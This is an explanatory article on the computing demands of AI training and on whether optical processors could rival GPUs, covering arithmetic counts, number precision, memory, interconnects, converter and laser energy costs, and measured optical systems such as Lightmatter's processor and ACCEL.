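# Optical, neuromorphic and quantum computing: could they replace GPUs for AI training?

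## What does AI training demand of a computer?

Optical, neuromorphic and quantum computers work on different principles from the digital chips used to train almost all AI models. An optical processor does arithmetic with light. A neuromorphic chip imitates the brain, usually by keeping memory beside its processing units and staying idle until a signal arrives. A quantum computer works on the quantum states of atoms, photons or tiny circuits. Engineers have proposed all three as successors to the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a digital silicon chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Used broadly, the term includes close relatives such as Google's TPU. Judging these proposals requires knowing what work a successor would take over.

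### Weights, errors and updates

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights from data, and inference runs the finished model. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. A layer mostly computes weighted sums. For each number it outputs, it multiplies every incoming number by a weight and adds up the products. A layer with three inputs and two outputs therefore has six weights, which fit in a grid, or matrix. Doing the sums for many tokens at once is matrix multiplication. The network applies simple nonlinear functions between layers, because without them the whole stack would be equivalent to a single matrix.

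Most network designs rely mainly on matrix multiplication, as Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, a review of optical hardware. This is also true of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others to find the relevant ones. A device that only multiplied matrices could therefore, in principle, do most of the arithmetic.

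Training repeats a cycle. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of text and typically predicts the next token at each position. A formula then turns the errors into one number, the loss. Backpropagation works from the last layer to the first to find a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A program called the optimizer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again with new text.

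Backpropagation is mostly matrix multiplication too. Suppose a layer computes Y = XW, where X holds its inputs and W its weights, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. The layer then needs two more products:

- GWᵀ, the error signal for the layer below (the ᵀ means that rows and columns change places)
- XᵀG, the gradient for the layer's own weights

So training takes three multiplications per layer, while inference takes one. The hardware must also use the same weights in the forward and backward passes, and it must either store X until the backward pass reaches that layer or recompute it then.

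### Counting the arithmetic

One multiplication and one addition make a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, which counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP). Each weight takes part in one MAC per token in each of the three products. That gives 2 FLOP for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, a derivation that *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, sets out line by line. The total for a training run is therefore

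C = 6ND

where N is the number of active weights and D the number of training tokens. "Active" matters because many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their weights. NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs, trained one with 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active, on 20 trillion tokens, as it reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The rule puts that run at about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

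The rule leaves out the part of attention that multiplies data by data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also omits this part because it is typically less than 10% of the total computation. But its share grows with the length of the text. A formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) shows that, for a standard design, it adds a fraction s/6h to the rest of the work, where s is the text length in tokens and h is the width of the network. At a width of 8,192, this is about 8% for texts of 4,096 tokens and 100% for texts of 49,000 tokens.

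A large run with N = 2 × 10¹¹ parameters and D = 5 × 10¹³ tokens needs C = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take about 1,900 years. Together, 50,000 such chips do 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the run in 1.2 million seconds, or about 14 days. Inference needs only the forward pass, so generating a 1,000-token answer with the same model takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is less than half a second of arithmetic for one chip.

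### A GPU of 2026

A rival would have to compete with Rubin, NVIDIA's current GPU, which supports several number formats. A floating-point number stores a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and some digits of precision. With fewer bits per number, a chip can do more operations in the same area and move less data. The rates below are NVIDIA's listed peaks for training.

| Format | Bits per number | Peak operations per second | Energy per operation at peak |
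|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.6 pJ |
| FP8 | 8 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.14 pJ |
| NVFP4 | 4, plus shared scale factors | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 0.07 pJ |

The energy column is an estimate. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 of these GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts each. Dividing that by the peak rate gives the figures in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A MAC uses twice the energy listed. The figures are best read as lower bounds, because real training runs fall short of the peak rate and the 100-megawatt plan relies on running the chips at energy-saving settings. The GPU alone is rated at 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

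Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, which it can read at 19.2 terabytes a second. Its links to the other GPUs in its rack carry 3 terabytes a second. Older documents list these speeds as 22 and 3.6 terabytes a second. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reported that NVIDIA lowered both without announcing the change.

A chip needs more than fast matrix multiplication to be useful for training. To rival GPUs, it must meet five demands at once, most of which are less strict for inference.

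### Precision

Gradients are often much smaller than the weights they change. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again, no matter how many times the update is repeated. Developers avoid this problem by mixing formats. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a method in which the chip multiplies mostly 4-bit numbers but adds up the products in 32 bits. The method also keeps the main copy of the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's records in 32 bits.

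Four bits allow only a few values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. NVFP4 extends their range by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor and the whole matrix a 32-bit one. Rounding to the nearest value would always turn a scaled gradient of 2.2 into 2, and over a long training run such errors add up in one direction. Stochastic rounding instead rounds it to 3 a fifth of the time and to 2 otherwise, so the average is 2.2.

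With these measures, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, almost the same as the 62.62% it scored when trained with 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA used the same approach for the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, and in the company's checks its loss stayed within about 0.4% of 16-bit training on average. But both runs used more than 4 bits for around 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, and for other sensitive parts.

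That exception seems to be necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques available and still saw an 8-billion-weight model diverge, meaning that its training broke down, after 300 billion tokens when every layer was 4-bit. Smaller models trained the same way on shorter runs had not diverged. The ranking of methods also did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at first. Coarse multiplication is evidently tolerable if the errors average out and something else keeps accurate totals, but for any new hardware with noisy arithmetic, a short demonstration on a small network is weak evidence that a long run would remain stable.

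Inference has no gradients to preserve. A developer can round the weights once, test the result and raise the precision of whatever suffers.

### Rewriting the weights

Every update changes the weights. If the example run used batches of 50 million tokens, it would make a million updates in its 14 days, one every 1.2 seconds. Digital memory handles this easily. Such frequent updates are much harder for a device that stores a weight as a physical property, such as the setting of an optical component, if the setting changes slowly or imprecisely, or can be changed only a limited number of times.

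In inference the weights stay the same, so a slow or inefficient way of setting them may be acceptable. Attention is the exception, because both of the matrices it multiplies are computed from the input text and change with every input. Zhu and colleagues find that optical meshes with slowly tunable parts suit fixed weights but are poorly suited to attention, while designs with fast modulators on both inputs can handle it. A device too small to hold the whole model has a related problem, since it must reload weights partway through each pass.

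### Memory

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. In 32 bits, a weight and its gradient take 4 bytes each, and a common optimizer, Adam, adds two running averages of 4 bytes each. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 550 billion weights needs 8.8 terabytes, the full memory of 31 Rubin GPUs, before counting the inputs stored for the backward pass. Those inputs can take so much memory that developers sometimes discard them and run the forward pass again, as in the Megatron-LM paper. This raises the computation from 6 to 8 FLOP per weight and token. For inference in NVFP4, the same model would need roughly 310 gigabytes, which fits on two GPUs with room for the text being processed.

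Memory capacity is easier to supply than memory bandwidth. At its peak 8-bit rate, a Rubin GPU does about 900 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each byte many times. Training makes this possible because each fetched weight can be used for thousands of tokens in the batch.

Inference can strain memory bandwidth more than training does. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and when it serves a single user, the GPU performs only 2 operations with each 8-bit weight it fetches. Reading all 288 gigabytes of the GPU's memory takes 15 milliseconds, so a model that filled that memory and used every weight for each token would be limited to about 67 tokens a second on one GPU, however fast its arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by using each read to serve many users, but NVIDIA still describes this phase of inference as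 limited by the memory system. A rival to the GPU could therefore gain an advantage by computing inside its memory, but would gain little from faster multiplication alone.

### Links between chips

No single chip can hold a large model or train it in reasonable time, so developers split the work across many chips. Groups of chips process different parts of a batch and must then combine their gradients. If all 2 × 10¹¹ weights of the example model are active, one set of 32-bit gradients takes up 800 gigabytes, and every update requires a new set. Mixtures of experts add traffic within each layer, because a token's next expert may be on another chip. NVIDIA connects the 72 GPUs in a rack so that each can reach any other directly, and a slower network joins the racks.

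*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, gives a rule for how fast the links must be. For the larger version of the model, data transfer can overlap completely with computation as long as the chip does no more than 6,144 FLOP for each byte that its links can carry in the same time. A chip that sustained Rubin's peak 8-bit rate would need about 2.8 terabytes a second, close to what Rubin has if one counts both directions. More bandwidth than this brings little benefit. A rival processor ten times as fast would need links ten times as fast, or it would spend most of its time waiting for data.

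Inference needs fewer chips than training. A small model runs on a single chip and a large one usually fits within a rack, and the chips don't exchange gradients.

### Changing designs

Model designs change every few months. DeepSeek-V4 introduced two new forms of attention that compress the record of earlier text. At a million tokens, this record is about 2% of the size it would be in a common design. The model trains most of its weights with Muon, an optimizer that applies ten rounds of matrix operations to each matrix of accumulated gradients before updating the weights. DeepSeek's engineers made these changes in software, on chips others had already designed. They also rewrote the code that overlaps computation with data transfer, which alone sped up general inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times on both NVIDIA's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

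A machine built around one fixed operation would have missed some of this or passed it on to a conventional chip. In *Beyond Silicon*, a survey of unconventional hardware, Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026) say that digital chips dominate mainly because they are easy to manufacture and program and have mature tools, not because the alternatives are fundamentally incapable. That is encouraging for rivals in principle, but it means they will need tools and factories as well as better physics.

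A finished model's design no longer changes, so a specialised chip is safer to build for inference than for training, though its maker still risks a successor model working differently.

### Displacing GPUs or working beside them

Many of the GPU's rivals are also silicon chips, so it is misleading to describe the contest, as people often do, as one between silicon and its successor. Optical processors often guide light through channels in silicon, and manufacturers make many neuromorphic chips with the same technology as ordinary processors. Fischer and colleagues leave two of the best known, Loihi and TrueNorth, out of their survey for that reason. The question is whether a different way of computing can displace the digital GPU, meaning that developers would train most large models without it.

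Working alongside GPUs is much easier than replacing them, and some technologies already do it. NVIDIA's newest network switches carry data as light, using optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, and the company says this cuts network power about fivefold. These optical links move data but do no arithmetic. NVIDIA also sells racks of another digital chip, the Groq 3 LPX, to speed up inference alongside Rubin. Products like these can succeed commercially while increasing demand for GPUs, because they make each GPU more useful. To replace GPUs in training, a technology would have to do the matrix multiplications for both the forward and backward passes, and still have an advantage after accounting for the memory, links and conversions they require.

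## How does an optical processor compute, and where does its energy go?

An optical processor represents numbers by properties of light, such as its brightness, and multiplies them by sending the light through components that dim, delay or combine it. This makes it an analog computer, which works with continuous physical quantities instead of bits. But its inputs come from digital memory and its results have to return there. Converting the data to light and back takes much of the energy, and in a small device it can take more than a GPU would use for the whole calculation.

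### One multiplication, step by step

Consider a layer with three inputs and two outputs. Suppose the inputs are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and the weights leading to the first output are 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The correct answer is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, describe the chain of components that would compute it:

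1. For each input, a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns the stored digits into a voltage.
2. A modulator uses the voltage to set the power of a laser beam. The three beams now carry, say, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 milliwatts.
3. Each beam passes through an element that transmits a share of the light equal to the weight. The beams leave with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 milliwatts.
4. All three land on one photodetector, which produces a current proportional to the total, 0.8 milliwatts. The addition needs no circuit of its own.
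5. An amplifier turns this small current into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the voltage into digits.

The second output needs its own copies of the beams, three more weights and another detector. Copying a beam takes only a splitter, though each copy is dimmer than the original. A core for an N×N matrix therefore has N inputs, N outputs and N² weights. It does all N² multiplications while the light crosses the chip, which takes less than 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). In most designs, digital circuits then apply the nonlinear function and store the results, and the next layer starts again with the DACs.

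### Why the speed of light is not the advantage

Light in an optical processor travels at most twice as fast as signals in an electronic one, so McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, rejects the speed of light as the reason optical computers would be fast. Light in a silicon channel travels at about 0.4 times its speed in a vacuum, compared with about 0.2 times for signals in the wires of an electronic chip and about 0.43 times for those on a circuit board.

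McMahon, a physicist at Cornell University, lists 11 features of optics that could give it an advantage and expects three to matter most. The first is bandwidth. Optical signals can use a range of frequencies about 100,000 times as wide as electronic ones, so many wavelengths can carry separate numbers through the same channel at once. The second is the number of beams that can work in parallel, which exceeds a million in systems that send light through open space. On a flat chip, however, electronics can do more in parallel, because a square centimetre holds about 10¹⁰ transistors but only 10⁶ optical components. The third is that light can pass through a device with almost no loss of energy, so the multiplication itself produces little heat.

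None of the three is likely to be enough alone. For example, if data can enter a processor at only 10 gigahertz, most of the bandwidth is wasted. Making the core larger is more promising, because an N×N core performs N² multiplications for only N inputs and N outputs, so each conversion supports more arithmetic as N grows. McMahon estimates that, with current electronics, optical processors will probably need N above 10,000 to gain an advantage in energy or throughput.

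### The main designs

Optical designs differ mostly in how they represent the weights. An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half and recombines them. The waves reinforce each other if they arrive in step and cancel if they arrive out of step, so the delay controls how the light divides between two exits. A mesh of interferometers can multiply by any matrix after software breaks the matrix into simpler factors and calculates each interferometer's delay.

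Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that a signal in an N×N mesh crosses up to N + 1 tunable splitters, each of which absorbs or scatters about 5% of the light. These losses dim the signal about 31-fold at N = 64 and about 930-fold at N = 128. The researchers consider meshes larger than 100×100 feasible if engineers reduce the loss per splitter.

A microring weight bank assigns a different wavelength to each input. Each microring is a tiny loop of waveguide that responds to one of these wavelengths, sending an adjustable share of its light to one detector and leaving the rest for another. Subtracting one detector's current from the other's gives a weighted sum of the inputs, with positive or negative weights. The number of usable wavelengths limits the size of the bank. To avoid distorting the signals, the rings need a frequency range of at least 10 × N × f, where N is the number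 of inputs and f is the sampling rate. A bank with 64 inputs sampled at 10 gigahertz would need 6.4 terahertz, but a typical ring's response repeats about every 1 terahertz.

Rings also need something to hold them at their setting. A heater that draws 2 milliwatts per ring uses 2 pJ per MAC at 1 gigahertz, because each ring performs only a billion MACs a second, however large the matrix. That is about seven times what a Rubin GPU uses for an 8-bit MAC. Phase-change materials avoid this energy use because they keep their state without power, but Zhu and colleagues warn that they wear out with repeated rewriting, which makes them doubtful for training.

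The time-multiplexed crossbar stores no weights in the optics. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Lightening-Transformer*, proposed a version that encodes both matrices as light. When a beam carrying x meets one carrying y, the waves add at one exit and subtract at the other. A detector measures power, which is proportional to the square of the wave's height, so the difference between the two readings is proportional to

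(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy

Twelve wavelengths do this simultaneously in the same components, and the detectors add up the products. *ENLighten* (2025) explains that the beams form a grid, so the core multiplies two whole matrices in one clock cycle. With 12 rows, 12 columns and 12 wavelengths, it performs 1,728 MACs per cycle. Each beam serves a full row or column, so the core encodes only 288 numbers per cycle instead of the 3,456 that separate units would need. The detectors can also collect charge over three cycles before an ADC reads them, which cuts the number of output conversions to a third.

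Passive diffractive layers are simpler. They contain fixed structures that delay different parts of a beam by different amounts. As the light spreads out, the parts overlap and interfere, so each input affects many outputs. *Integrated photonic computing* (Qin, Pong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of elements per layer grows in proportion to N, compared with N² for a mesh. However, manufacturing fixes the weights of a purely passive layer, so it can only run an already trained model. Engineers can add heaters or other tunable parts to make a layer adjustable.

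### The cost of the light

For the laser, Zhu and colleagues use this formula:

P = (10^((S + L)/10) × 2^b / η) × 1/(1 − 0.1^(R/10))

Here S is the required signal-to-noise margin and L is the total optical loss, both in decibels. b is the number of output bits, and η is the share of the laser's electrical power that becomes light. R, also in decibels, measures how completely a modulator can darken a beam. Every 10 decibels of loss multiplies the power by ten, and every extra bit doubles it. A modulator with R = 10 adds only 11% to the power. Laser efficiency matters more. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume 9% for lasers mounted on silicon, so each watt of light takes about 11 watts of electricity.

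Doubling the power for each extra bit of precision may not be enough. Photons arrive at random, which causes unavoidable fluctuations called shot noise. *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a paper from McMahon's group, gives the resulting signal-to-noise ratio as the square root of the number of photons detected. Halving the error takes four times as much light, so each extra bit quadruples the power where shot noise sets the limit.

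Even so, the light itself can take very little energy. Computing a whole weighted sum to an accuracy of 1% takes 10,000 photons, or about 0.001 pJ at a common telecom wavelength, however many products the sum includes. Losses add to this, sometimes enormously. A crossbar made of absorbing cells delivers only 1/N² of each input's light to each output, or a millionth at N = 1,000. In a design that avoids such losses, most of the energy is used for things other than light. McMahon notes that the light accounted for less than 1% of the total in the group's analysis of large language models.

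### The cost of the conversions

For both kinds of converter, Zhu and colleagues use the formula

P = F × 2^b × f

where f is the number of conversions a second and F is the energy per conversion step, a standard measure of a converter's quality. One conversion therefore costs F × 2^b. An N×N core needs about 2N conversions, N going in and N coming out, for N² MACs, so the conversion energy per MAC is

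2N × F × 2^b / N² = 2F × 2^b / N

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put F at about 0.015 pJ for both DACs and ADCs at a billion conversions a second. A conversion then costs 3.8 pJ at 8 bits and 61 pJ at 12 bits, which gives these energies per MAC:

| Core size | 8 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|
| N = 64 | 0.12 pJ | 1.9 pJ |
| N = 1,000 | 0.008 pJ | 0.12 pJ |

The 8-bit figure is in line with the energy model in *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026), which assumes 2 pJ for a DAC and 4 pJ for an ADC.

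For comparison, the earlier estimates for a Rubin GPU come to about 0.29 pJ per MAC in FP8 and 1.2 pJ in BF16. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) lists figures for the older H100 that imply 1.4 pJ at 16 bits. At N = 64 and 8 bits, the converters would use about 40% as much energy as the Rubin GPU uses in total. At 12 bits, they would use more than the GPU does even in BF16. At N = 1,000, the energy used for conversion looks small at 8 bits and tolerable at 12.

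Amplifiers add more energy per MAC in small cores than in large ones. Each output needs an amplifier that draws about 30 milliwatts, or 30 pJ per result at 1 gigahertz. This raises the total for the 8-bit core with N = 64 to 0.59 pJ per MAC, twice the GPU's figure. Running at 10 gigahertz spreads the amplifier's power over more results, but ADCs are less efficient at that speed, so the total is still 0.31 pJ. For N = 1,000, the total is between 0.02 and 0.04 pJ. A wide core could therefore use about a tenth of the GPU's energy per MAC, not counting the energy for lasers, weights and memory.

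Most of that advantage disappears when Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues include the energy for lasers and weights. Their best case is a matrix of around 100×100 microrings that hold their settings without power. It reaches at most 15 trillion operations per joule, or 0.13 pJ per MAC. Meshes reach 0.2 pJ, while crossbars of absorbing cells need at least 5 pJ. These processors would have 8-bit inputs and outputs, but noise would limit their accuracy to that of a digital chip with 4-bit weights. Rubin needs about 0.14 pJ per MAC in its 4-bit format, which is only matched by the best optical case, whose estimate leaves out memory.

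Higher precision is not a realistic solution. McMahon thinks any analog computer would struggle to exceed an effective 10 bits. A GPU can sum 4-bit products in 32 bits, but an optical core has to pass each sum through an ADC. The exact sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers can need 26 bits, and an 8-bit ADC keeps only eight of them. If a layer is wider than the core, the processor must also split the sum into parts and usually rounds each part separately.

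### A simulation against three GPUs

Simple estimates like these leave out much of a working system. Zhu and colleagues tried to include more of it with SimPhony, a simulator that accounts for lasers, modulators, detectors, converters and memory. They modelled an interferometer mesh, a microring bank and a time-multiplexed crossbar, all with eight 8×8 cores, 12 wavelengths, 8-bit precision and a 5-gigahertz clock. One task multiplied four vectors of 512 numbers by a fixed 512×1,024 weight matrix. The other was part of an attention calculation that compared four vectors with 1,024 tokens. Each task required about 2.1 million MACs.

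They compared the results with three earlier NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, H100 and B200. The crossbar was more energy-efficient than the B200, the newest of the three, and competitive with the A100 when they also counted operations per square millimetre of chip. The mesh and the microring bank did worse because of their converters, data movement and control circuits.

This is the strongest result for optics among the system-level estimates, but there are reasons for some caution. Several of the review's authors had designed the winning crossbar, *Lightening-Transformer*. The optical figures come from a model, not a working chip, the tasks were tiny, and Rubin has since replaced the B200. *Metadevices that compute* also warns that published optical figures differ in precision, tasks and what they count as an operation, so comparing them with GPU figures does not demonstrate an advantage in real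 applications.

In simulations of a single core, Zhu and colleagues found that larger matrices and more wavelengths improved efficiency, because the same fixed power supported more arithmetic. Raising the clock speed helped less and less. Adding bits of precision increased energy use steeply, which they call a "precision wall". DACs and modulators together used the most energy throughout, ahead of lasers and data movement. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) simulated a different optical design running a small image model, and there the ADCs used the most energy, so which converter uses the most evidently depends on the design.

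### Attention and negative numbers

Zhu and colleagues left the mesh out of the attention task because a mesh cannot practically perform it. Software can calculate a mesh's settings in advance when the weights are fixed, but the matrices in attention change with every input, so the mesh would need new settings each time.

Calculating the delays is slow. Factoring a 12×12 matrix and working out its delays takes about 1.5 milliseconds on a conventional processor. The optical multiplication takes less than 100 picoseconds, so the mesh could have done 15 million multiplications in that time. The attention task in the simulation involves a 512×1,024 matrix, which contains about 3,600 blocks of that size. Preparing them one after another would take more than five seconds. Setting the components then takes between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds, also much longer than the multiplication.

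Training creates the same problem for ordinary layers because it constantly updates the weights. The example run in the previous section had 2 × 10¹¹ weights, or about 1.4 billion 12×12 blocks. Sharing the work equally, 50,000 processors would take about 42 seconds to factor them, but an update was due every 1.2 seconds. Faster software might narrow the gap, and training methods that adjust the delays directly would avoid the factoring.

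Microrings can change their weights more quickly but struggle with negative numbers. There is no such thing as a beam of −3 milliwatts, so a device that encodes numbers as brightness needs at least one of the two matrices to be free of negative values. Weights usually fit this limit, since a pair of detectors can supply their sign while the inputs stay positive. In attention, both matrices contain both signs. The usual remedy is to split each into positive and negative parts:

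(X₊ − X₋)(Y₊ − Y₋) = X₊Y₊ − X₊Y₋ − X₋Y₊ + X₋Y₋

Without a direct way to represent negative numbers, an optical processor needs up to four multiplications instead of one, and two to four times as much hardware. Designs that use the phase of light avoid this, because a wave shifted by half a cycle acts as a negative number. The time-multiplexed crossbar uses phase and can also change both matrices at every clock cycle, so it handles attention much better than the other designs.

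### Size, noise and memory

Optical components cannot be much smaller than the wavelength of the light they guide, and most are far larger. A modulator in *Lightening-Transformer* measures 260 by 20 micrometres. The smaller of the paper's two proposed chips covers 60 square millimetres and does 13,824 MACs per cycle at 5 gigahertz and 4-bit precision. About 250 of these chips would be needed to match the peak 4-bit rate of one Rubin GPU. A single core with N = 1,000 is hard to build in any of these ways. At the 900 square micrometres per weight that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume for microrings, its million weights would cover 900 square millimetres, slightly more than the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece.

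Noise comes from the lasers and amplifiers as well as the photons. Imperfect manufacturing and heat leaking between neighbouring components cause steadier errors. In a circuit simulation of the *Lightening-Transformer* design, which included some of these effects, a random 12-term sum was off by 2.6% at 4 bits and another by 3.4% at 8 bits. The finer converters did not reduce the error, which suggests that noise was the limit. This may be good enough for inference. Anderson and colleagues measured the errors of a small optical setup, added them to a simulated language model and found that it performed nearly as well as a digital one unless the noise was very high. Training tolerates errors less well, especially a steady bias such as that caused by heat from a neighbouring component, because it would not average out over many updates.

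Perhaps the most stubborn difficulty is the lack of a good optical memory. Some materials can hold weights, but intermediate results must also be stored, and light does not stay in place. The processor must therefore convert the output of nearly every layer to digital form, store it and later turn it back into light. Training adds to this burden because the processor must keep inputs for the backward pass. An optical core relies on the same kind of electronic memory as a GPU. *Lightening-Transformer* assumes more than a terabyte a second of memory bandwidth to keep its cores busy.

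### The case for better designs

Most of the researchers who document these costs still think optics can win. One of their arguments is about scale. To multiply an n×d matrix by a d×k matrix, Anderson and colleagues estimate the energy as

E = (nd + dk) × E_load + nk × E_detect + ndk × E_optical

Multiplying an n×d matrix by a d×k matrix takes ndk multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). The number of values to load and detect grows more slowly than this, so the energy spent on loading and detecting per MAC falls as the matrices grow. The optical energy per MAC also falls, ideally in proportion to 1/d, because a longer sum needs no more photons in total. In a digital chip, the energy per MAC stays roughly constant. One estimate is that an optical system could run a model with 530 billion weights on about 1/140 of the energy of an A100, assuming the A100 uses 0.3 pJ per MAC. Rubin uses almost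 the same energy per MAC in FP8, so the comparison is still current at that precision.

Such a system would have to multiply a vector by a 10,000×10,000 matrix every 0.1 nanoseconds. If each of the matrix's 100 million weights were the size of a microring, together they would cover 900 square centimetres. McMahon therefore thinks the best near-term prospect is systems that send beams through open space between flat arrays of pixels, and that one such multiplication per nanosecond might suffice. Commercial light modulators already have about 10 million pixels, but they operate far too slowly. Anderson and colleagues say that the necessary components exist separately, but that no one has yet solved the problem of combining them into a system that is large, fast and efficient at the same time. Their estimate also assumes that the weights are loaded once and reused forever, so it applies to inference,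 not to training.

Zhu and colleagues put more weight on reducing the number of conversions. They describe their simulated designs as baselines and review several ways to improve them. A capacitor beside each microring can hold the ring's voltage, so one DAC can serve a whole column and the number of DACs drops from N² to N. Restricting the weights to a regular pattern has cut the number of adjustable parameters by up to 75% with little loss of accuracy on small tasks. Other groups report similar savings. In the *ROSA* (2026) simulations, combining partial results while they were still optical signals reduced the product of energy and delay by 29%, or 37% with further tuning.

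Replacing the conventional DACs with optical ones would bring a much larger gain. *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (2026) projects that its system would perform about 3 trillion operations per joule with conventional DACs, less than half of Rubin's 7 trillion in FP8. If optical DACs could reduce the energy use to that of the modulators, the figure would rise to about 200 trillion. That would be a decisive lead over Rubin, but optical DACs still need development, and they would not solve the problem of memory.

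McMahon suggests choosing tasks, where possible, whose data already arrives as light, such as images from a camera or signals in an optical fibre, so that the input needs no conversion. The text used to train a language model is stored as digits, so an optical processor would have to convert all of it to light.

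## What have optical processors run so far, and what do they suit?

Optical processors have classified images, solved small optimisation problems and, since April 2026, helped to run a language model with 70 billion weights. Nearly all of this work used networks that had already been trained on digital computers. Developers often advertise these systems by their operations per joule, but only some of these figures are measurements, and others describe designs that nobody has built.

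| System | Trillion operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor (2025) | 0.8 at 16 bits | Measured on the processor, without its server |
| ACCEL, an image classifier (2023) | 74,800, or 4,950 on a stricter count | Measured, including laser, memory and control |
| DUET, a general-purpose core (2026) | 9.5 with fixed weights, 4.6 for attention | Projected for a larger and much faster design |
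| Microsoft's analog optical computer (2025) | 500 at 8 bits | Projected for a design with 25 modules |
| Neurophos's Tulkas T100 | 235 to 470 at 4 bits | Company projection for a chip due in 2028 |
| NVIDIA's Rubin GPU | 1.6 at 16 bits, 7 at 8 bits, 14 at 4 bits | Estimated from peak rates and planned power |

### Lightmatter's processor

*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), from the US company Lightmatter, reports the fullest test of ordinary AI models on optical hardware. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), the company's processor combines six chips in one package, with 50 billion transistors and 1 million optical components. It ran the image classifier ResNet, the early language model BERT and DeepMind's algorithm for playing Atari games, all without retraining.

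Four optical cores, each holding a 128×128 matrix, do the multiplication. Each block of numbers shares an exponent, much as in NVFP4, so the converters only have to handle the remaining digits. In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) report that a small ResNet kept 97.8% of its 32-bit accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They work for a competitor, Lightelligence, which makes their favorable report more credible.

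The processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about half as many operations per joule as Rubin achieves at 16 bits, and it would take about 60 of these processors to match the speed of one Rubin GPU. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lightmatter because its control chips use an older 12-nanometre process, but the 78 watts also leave out the two Intel processors in the host server. Electronics use about 98% of the measured power.

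### ACCEL and LightGen

ACCEL, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, has by far the highest measured efficiency but does the narrowest job. Light from an image passes through two etched plates, which act as layers with fixed weights, and lands on a 32×32 grid of photodiodes. For each possible answer, stored one-bit weights connect every photodiode to either a positive or a negative line. The voltage difference between the lines is the score for that answer, and a comparator picks the highest score, so the chip needs no ADC.

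Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues (2023) tested the chip described in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* on photographs of sorrel horses, ambulances and wardrobes. It classified 82.0% of them correctly, taking 72 nanoseconds and using 4.4 nanojoules per image. The energy figure includes the laser, memory and control circuits.

ACCEL's operations per joule depend on how operations are counted. The highest figure is based on 328 million operations per image, more than 99% of them done by light passing through the plates. A stricter count uses the 21.7 million operations that LeNet, a small digital network, would need for the same accuracy, which lowers the efficiency 15-fold.

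An NVIDIA A100 used 18.5 millijoules per image at the same accuracy, about 4 million times as much as ACCEL. But the A100 processed the images one at a time, which is an inefficient way to use a GPU. At 0.3 pJ per MAC, the arithmetic for 21.7 million operations would take only about 3 microjoules, so nearly all of the A100's energy went on overheads that larger batches would have spread across many images. Even the arithmetic alone would take about 700 times as much energy as ACCEL used. That advantage is useful for a camera that must react in nanoseconds, but we can infer little from it about language models, which need many layers, changeable weights and text as input.

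The LightGen chip extends optical computing from recognising images to generating them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation*, put millions of optical neurons on the chip and used it to generate images, remove noise, change artistic styles and produce three-dimensional scenes. They found that its end-to-end speed and energy efficiency were both more than 100 times better than those of leading electronic chips. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *New optical chip can help advance generative AI*, the chip does everything optically, from reading an image to producing a new one. This avoids converting between light and electronics between layers, at least for images.

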